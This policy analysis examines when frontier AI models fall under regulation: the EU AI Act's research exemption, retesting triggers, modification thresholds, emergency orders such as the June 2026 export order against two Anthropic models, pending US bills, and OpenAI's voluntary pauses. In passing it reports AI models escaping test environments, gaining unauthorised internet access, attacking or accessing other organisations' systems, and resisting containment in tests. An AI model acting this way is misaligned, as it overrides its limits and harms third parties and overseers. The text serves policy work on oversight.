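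OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

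The first review comes at a sensible point, because the company can still limit what the model can access before staff depend on it. But OpenAI conducts the review itself, and the model has to undergo tests beforehand. A test of hacking ability can lead a model of unknown ability to attack something, so the developer needs strong containment before it knows whether the model has crossed a threshold.

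Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

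If a capability trigger applies only at release, a company could avoid a determination on its strongest model by never releasing it. The company could still use that model to speed up its research, and the duties attached to release would give it another reason to keep the model internal.

### The research exemption

Whether the AI Act covers models before release became an urgent question in 2026, when models from three companies got out of test environments. The cases included the Hugging Face breach and Claude's attacks on three organisations. OpenAI's models had already interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies.

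Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies point out that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office's powers extend before release.

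The Commission holds that a developer's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the large pre-training run. The notification rule supports this, since a duty to notify before training ends would make little sense if the Act could not apply until release. Developers can reply that the rule concerns models being prepared for the market, and can point to Recital 112, which describes early notice as a way for the AI Office to anticipate a release.

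The two positions differ little for a model that the developer releases, because the Commission can ask how the developer managed the model's risks during development. A model that never leaves the company is a harder case. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

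Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run counts as the same model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a released model, the Commission could argue that both belong to one lifecycle and that the Act covers both. The argument would fail if OpenAI had trained the research model separately.

The exemption also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition fits a planned experiment better than an accident in which a model breaks into another company's systems.

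Pistillo argues that the exemption ends when a developer's staff start using a model, even if the public never gets it. The Act applies when a developer puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its model into such a system should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Most useful internal models would be built into such a system, because they need software and access to other systems to do any work.

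Recital 97 also gives developers a counter-argument, because it exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption would probably cover a model that sorts a company's invoices, but probably not one that writes much of the code for the company's next commercial product. A company could also keep the model away from its European staff, although Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if those staff used the model's output.

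A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo distinguishes scientific research from product research by the scale and purpose of the work, an approach borrowed from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. A model deliberately trained to misbehave in a controlled experiment would probably count as science, while a model used to make training cheaper would not. Scale is an unreliable guide, though, since some of the world's largest projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are purely scientific.

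The wording of the Act better supports developers when they are only testing a model and never intend to release it, but it better supports the Commission once European staff use the model in their work. The Commission has not waited for the dispute to be resolved. Soares reports that it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act on the RubyGems incident. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the summer's breaches could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

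OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. An authority that learns about unreleased models mainly through incident reports could therefore miss a model that escaped without doing enough damage to require a report.

Legislators could settle much of this by treating use by staff as a trigger in its own right and requiring secure containment for any test of a dangerous capability. The containment rule would not depend on a determination, so it could apply before anyone knew what the model could do.

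### Before and after release

Under the White House order, the determination comes late in development, when the government gets up to 30 days of access before trusted partners receive the model. Tests at that stage can be realistic because the model is nearly finished and the developer can supply it with its safeguards on or off. A finding can still influence who gets the model first and which flaws they fix before the public launch. But it comes too late to affect training, and the developer's staff may have been using the model for months.

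After release, users find abilities that the developer's tests missed, and outside researchers can run their own tests. The developer can still restrict or withdraw a closed model, but not an open-weight one. Even withdrawal may achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down one model and is using another. By the time an authority finishes examining a model, the company may have replaced it with a stronger one.

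Under the EU guidelines, the date on which a developer's duties begin depends on how its model entered the stricter class. If the Commission designates the model under the Annex XIII criteria, the duties begin when the Commission informs the developer. If the developer failed to give the Commission a required notification, the duties date back to when the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities, so staying silent brings no legal advantage if the omission is discovered.

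### Modification by other companies

The European Commission regards a model as the same model after its developer trains it further. Another company that modifies the model may become legally responsible for the new version, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's guidelines treat the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

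If the original developer used 3 × 10^25 operations, the modifier would have to use more than 10^25 to become responsible. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the fallback cutoff for a systemic-risk model is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, the fallback is a third of the cutoff for a better-informed modifier, which gives modifiers a reason to ask the original developer for the number.

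Few modifications currently use close to a third of the original model's training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Fine-tuning with far less compute has substantially changed models' capabilities. A company could use a thousandth of the original compute to train an open-weight model on computer security and remove its refusals. The result might be much more dangerous than the original, yet the compute used would be far below the indicative threshold. Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, without any of them reaching the threshold.

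The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a smaller modification had made a significant difference, but it would first have to find the modified model. The original developer might not know it existed, and the modifier might never have tested it for dangerous capabilities. For open-weight models, it would therefore help to ask before release what capabilities a competent outsider could add on a modest budget, and to include some fine-tuned versions in the original tests.

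### How a finding goes out of date

A model can become more capable without any change to the model itself. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a setup that preserved its reasoning. Similarly, a model that can plan an attack but not carry it out may succeed once someone connects it to a tool that runs commands and reports the results.

More computation at the time of use also raises the chance that a model will complete a task. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, in 20 independent attempts and over 99% in 100. A developer that tested the model when 100 attempts cost $10,000 might reasonably have dismissed the threat from small criminal groups. If the price fell to $100, the same 5% success rate would justify a different conclusion. This assumes that an attacker can recognise a success and that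 failed attempts don't alert the target.

Further training changes the model directly, and a developer may do it many times after release. Because the EU guidelines treat all the resulting versions as one model, a finding from May could still formally cover a version from November that has quite different abilities. The Commission's requirement to notify again after a substantial change partly addresses this problem, but it applies to developers that have successfully argued that their model does not belong in the stricter class.

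A finding can also go out of date in the other direction, because the EU compares a model with the most advanced ones. METR measures progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time. Pistillo notes that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the most advanced models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long after six months (2^(6/7)), so a model that matched them when its developer notified the Commission could be well behind half a year later.

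### Fixed intervals and triggering events

A law can require new tests on a fixed schedule or after particular events. A schedule is easy to enforce, since anyone can see whether a test is late. It also catches changes that the developer didn't make, such as someone else releasing a powerful new hacking tool. But a model can cross a threshold between tests. If it were equally likely to cross on any day, testing every six months would leave the crossing undetected for three months on average. For comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in about four months.

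Shorter intervals between tests cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest kind of audit costs up to $600,000. At that price, testing a model twice a year would cost $1.2 million, and testing it monthly would cost $7.2 million. Monthly tests would cut the average delay to about two weeks, but many would examine a model that hadn't changed. Anthropic found in 2024 that even three months between rounds led to rushed work.

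Event-based testing focuses effort on models that have changed, but the developer usually decides which changes call for testing. Google decides whether a new version needs a full assessment, and SB 53 lets large developers set out in their own frameworks how they determine that a model is "substantially modified".

Small updates can also add up. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, the legal trigger is 50%, and the developer must retest after any update that it expects to add at least five percentage points. Ten updates of three points each would take the model to 50% without a new test. The developer should instead compare each version with the last one that had a full test. In this example, the second update would require a retest because the total gain would be six points.

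The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, combines both approaches. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points that can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, inference compute or access to tools. They must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. For their most capable models on the market, they generally send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed.

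This is a good basis for a legal rule, but the law itself should specify the main events. These could include a set amount of additional training, a new kind of tool, a large increase in the computation available to users, and any serious incident. A finding that a model had not crossed a threshold would expire after six months or at the first such event. A finding that it had crossed one could remain in force until the developer produced evidence to overturn it, because models rarely lose a dangerous ability by accident. Small developers would need a cheaper test for minor updates, or they might put off security fixes to avoid paying for a full one.

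## Interim and emergency determinations

A developer may replace a model before a full review of it is finished. The Financial Stability Oversight Council took 17 months to designate MetLife as systemically important, about four times as long as OpenAI took to go from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra.

An interim determination is a temporary finding that applies until the authority finishes its full review. A law that allows one has to specify who may make it, how much evidence they need, what it restricts and when it expires. It should also give the developer a prompt hearing and settle whether anyone pays if the finding was wrong. When the US government forced a model off the market in June 2026, it had no such law to follow.

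### The June order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. It covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

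Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another American company had told officials researchers could get around the model's safeguards and use it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic, however, said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

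Two weeks later, the department let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. It withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, such as proactively looking for and addressing security risks.

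The department relied partly on its power to set "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also used a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls the use of these grounds against every foreigner unprecedented. The department had advised for years that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

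In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that even if the order was justified, the government improvised it from powers not designed for AI and gave Anthropic no due process. Anthropic said it supports a government power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The order showed that the government can stop a closed model within hours. But because there was no hearing, no independent party compared the two accounts of what the model could do.

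### Emergency powers over drugs and financial companies

Two older American laws contain the procedure that was missing in June. One lets the government temporarily ban a new drug (summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §811*), and the other lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council designate a company before hearing from it (summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §5323*).

| | Temporary drug scheduling, 21 U.S.C. 811(h) | The Council's emergency exception, 12 U.S.C. 5323(f) |
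|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The attorney general, through the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | Two-thirds of the Council's voting members, including its chair |
| Evidence needed | The ban is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety | Skipping the usual procedure is necessary or appropriate to prevent or reduce a threat to financial stability |
| Scope | Places a substance in Schedule I, the most restricted class | Removes one company's right to notice and a hearing before designation |
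| Notice | 30 days before the ban | Within 24 hours after the waiver |
| Expiry | Two years, plus one more while the government works on a permanent ban | None |
| Hearing afterwards | None on the temporary ban | The company has 10 days to ask, the hearing follows within 15 days and the decision within another 30 |
| Court review | No direct review | A lawsuit within 30 days of the final determination, limited to whether it was arbitrary and capricious |
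| Compensation for error | None | None |

Congress created the power to schedule drugs temporarily because chemists kept modifying drugs, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Temporary Scheduling Authority of the US Attorney General and the DEA*. A slightly altered molecule could stay legal while officials studied it. The ordinary procedure requires a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department, but the DEA's rule, reproduced by FindLaw, lets the agency schedule a drug temporarily without one. The DEA must still consider the pattern and scale of abuse and the risk to public health.

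The 30-day notice period can prevent a mistake. In August 2016, the DEA announced that it would temporarily ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people use for pain. It withdrew the plan in October, after users and members of Congress objected. However, 30 days would be too long for an AI model that was about to go on sale, unless the developer agreed to wait.

Court review is the drug law's weakest part. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that someone prosecuted under a temporary ban can challenge it in their defence. Under a similar AI law, a developer would have to release a blocked model and risk prison before a judge would consider whether the block was lawful.

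The Council's emergency exception provides a much better hearing. Under the ordinary procedure, the statute allows up to 120 days from the Council's notice to its final decision (30 to ask for a hearing, 30 to schedule it and 60 to decide). In an emergency, the company gets a final decision within 55 days of the notice. The Council's guidance, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also lets the Council skip the two-stage review that normally comes first. The four companies it designated after the financial crisis all went through the ordinary procedure, so nobody knows how well the exception would work.

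The exception lets an authority with strong evidence act without waiting for a hearing, but it does not lower the standard for designation. The drug law also lets an authority act on incomplete evidence, as OpenAI did when it first restricted work on Astra. An AI law needs both powers, but a finding based on incomplete evidence should expire much sooner than two years.

### What the European Commission can do quickly

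The AI Act does not let the Commission designate a model temporarily. The Commission's fastest option is an order under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the measure is too urgent to wait for the developer's response, the market surveillance regulation lets the Commission skip the usual ten working days for responding. The Commission must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

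The Commission could probably order a model off the market within days. It would still have to show that the order was necessary and appropriate, because the AI Act sets no lower standard of proof for emergencies. The order would not expire automatically, so the developer would depend on the Commission's review to end it.

The EU's platform laws, the DSA and the DMA, give the Commission clearer emergency powers. Under both, the Commission can order interim measures when a company appears to have broken the law, before it finishes proving the violation. The DSA requires an urgent risk of serious damage to users, while the DMA requires a risk of serious and irreparable damage to business or other users. Under both laws, the measures must have a time limit, but the Commission can renew them.

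The threat of an interim measure can be enough to make a company change its product. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid users for watching videos. The European Commission worried that the app would be addictive and announced on 22 April that it intended to suspend the payments. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. It later promised not to bring them back, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August.

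Copying the DSA's and DMA's interim measures into the AI Act would only partly fill the gap, because they deal with companies suspected of breaking their duties and don't place a company in a regulated class. The developer of the hypothetical hacking model would reply that it had no systemic-risk duties to break. For models above the compute threshold, the presumption already works like an interim determination, because the duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. For models below the threshold, legislators could let the Commission designate a model for 60 days after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

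### Emergency powers in the bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could learn of such a risk from the independent assessors that the largest developers would have to hire. An assessor that found one would have 72 hours to report it, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

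The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a disaster on a set scale. The secretary could therefore argue that a risk is imminent if it exists now, even if the disaster might be months away. Under that reading, tests like those Britain's AI Security Institute ran on Astra would be much more useful than under Anthropic's draft bill, which requires the department to prove its case to a court.

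The secretary would begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explained in writing why there was no time. Suppose the secretary served an order on 1 March:

- The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asked on 6 March, the secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide by 5 April.
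- The provisional order would expire a week after that decision and never later than 15 April.
- To keep the model blocked after 12 April, the secretary would need to issue a final order with a written finding by that date. If the secretary had published relevant test methods, the finding would need a technical assessment that applied them.
- A final order issued on 12 April would last until 11 July. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

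Without a renewal, the model would be blocked for 132 days, long enough for a developer working at OpenAI's pace to replace it. To keep developers from avoiding an order by switching to another model, the bill would extend the order to modified versions and any later model trained largely on the blocked model's outputs, unless the secretary decided otherwise. This could also stop work on a successor if the developer had used the blocked model to write the successor's training data.

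At the hearing, the developer would see all the information the secretary had relied on, and the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But the secretary, or an officer the secretary chose, would judge the secretary's own decision. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. They could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but a lawsuit would not automatically suspend the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

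The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That seems intended to prevent another improvised order like the one in June. The government could still argue that an export restriction had a different purpose, such as keeping a model away from foreign intelligence services.

Emergency orders before release are less necessary under the MONITOR Act, because a model stays off the market until the government approves it. But that rule alone does not stop a developer's staff from using a dangerous model, or deal with a danger discovered after approval. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after becoming law, according to Hashim and colleagues, so the secretary might have to decide whether to halt a model before the law's evaluators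 and safety standards were in place.

A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, which would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says the bill would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. An emergency order would have no effect if the developer couldn't carry it out. By contrast, Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

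### When a court suspends the developer's duties

When a developer challenges an EU institution's decision in court, the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it until the final judgment. To get a suspension, the developer must show that it has a reasonable legal case and that the matter is urgent, meaning that it would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Losing money is rarely enough to show urgency, because a court can usually award money later. The judge also weighs the developer's interest in a suspension against the interest in applying the law immediately.

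The DSA required Amazon to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on its site. Amazon sought an interim suspension of this duty, arguing that the archive would reveal confidential information to competitors. The president of the General Court granted the suspension on 27 September 2023, but refused to suspend another duty, which required Amazon to offer customers recommendations not based on profiling. The vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension on 27 March 2024.

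The Commission appealed, and on 27 March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension, partly because the Commission had not had a chance to answer some of Amazon's arguments. He then applied the test himself, and accepted that Amazon had an arguable case and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm. But he decided against Amazon on the balance of interests, because a suspension might have lasted for years and he gave more weight to the legislators' aim of making the largest platforms safer than to Amazon's commercial interests. The suspension had excused Amazon from the duty for six months. Amazon lost the main case in 2025.

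ByteDance failed at an earlier step of the test. It argued that the DMA would force it to reveal strategic information about how TikTok profiles its users. In February 2024, the president of the General Court found that ByteDance had not shown that disclosure was a real risk or that it would cause serious and irreparable harm.

An AI developer would have its best chance of interim relief against a duty to publish information, because published information cannot be made secret again. It would have a much weaker case against giving test results to the Commission in confidence. A developer ordered to withdraw a model could plausibly show irreparable harm, since later compensation might not restore its lead over competitors. But it would have more difficulty than Amazon on the balance of interests, because keeping a model that can attack hospitals available is more dangerous than going without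 an archive of advertisements.

American courts use a similar test, and its outcome is not always predictable. In the two cases about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, one court granted temporary relief in March 2026 and another refused it in April.

### OpenAI's voluntary pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own work three times in 2026 without an order from any authority. In early August, it partially paused work on Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause on 18 August in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The broadest pause, from 20 September to 1 October, halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

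The September pause had some advantages over an official order. OpenAI did not have to persuade a judge or wait for documents, and it could stop training as well as use, whereas the June order against Anthropic only restricted access to finished models. The pause was also short enough for OpenAI to bear, and by the end the company had a specific remedy, running frontier training without live internet access.

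But OpenAI decided what to stop and when to start again, and nobody outside the company had a right to check either decision. A company might also be less willing to pause for three months than for 11 days, especially if a competitor was about to release a similar model. A law could build on voluntary pauses by requiring developers to report them and explain what had changed before work resumed. Reporting a pause should not lead to a fine, because that would give developers a reason not to pause.

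### Who pays for a wrong finding

None of the American emergency powers described here provides for compensating a company after a wrong finding. If the hypothetical hacking model earned $30 million a month, a mistaken 45-day block would cost its developer $45 million. American courts usually require a private company that wins a temporary injunction to put up money in case it later loses, but the federal government is exempt.

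A company can claim damages from the EU, but usually only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law, and even then it may recover little. The Commission blocked a merger by Schneider Electric, a French manufacturer, after failing to tell it clearly about one of the objections. Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion. In 2009 the Court of Justice agreed that the breach was serious, but limited the compensation to some of the costs of repeating the merger procedure.

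Full compensation would make officials more careful, but it might also deter them from acting when they should. An authority with a small budget might let a dangerous model go on sale because it could not afford to compensate the developer for a mistaken order. A better rule would compensate a developer only if the authority ignored evidence it already had or kept an order in force after the reason for it no longer applied. The authority would then not owe compensation for honest mistakes made in an emergency.

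### Temporary measures that last

Temporary measures can last much longer than planned. In February 2018, the DEA temporarily banned all drugs chemically related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. The ban was due to end after two years, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. The ban may well have been right, but its expiry date did not force a final decision, because letting it lapse would have made potentially lethal drugs easier to sell.

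Officials who had blocked an AI model would have the same difficulty. If they lifted the order and an attack followed, everyone would know whom to blame, but few people would notice the benefits lost by keeping a harmless model off the market. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to make a new finding for each renewal but doesn't limit the number of renewals. It would be safer to let the secretary issue the first order alone but require a court or an independent panel to approve any renewal.

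A short order does not by itself justify acting on weaker evidence. Suppose a block costs $1 million a day (C) if the model is harmless and prevents an average of $10 million of harm a day (L) if it is dangerous. Blocking is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds C / (C + L), which is 1/11, or about 9%. This cutoff is the same for a 45-day block as for a 90-day one, because the cost and the benefit grow at the same rate. The advantage of a short order is that the authority must reassess the risk. If it first estimated the probability at 15% and better tests reduce that to 2%, the block should end.

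This calculation treats each day's harm as separate, but some decisions can't be reversed. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours in June, but not an open-weight one. An authority with serious but incomplete evidence therefore has a much stronger case for delaying an open-weight release by 45 days than for suspending a closed model that its developer is monitoring.
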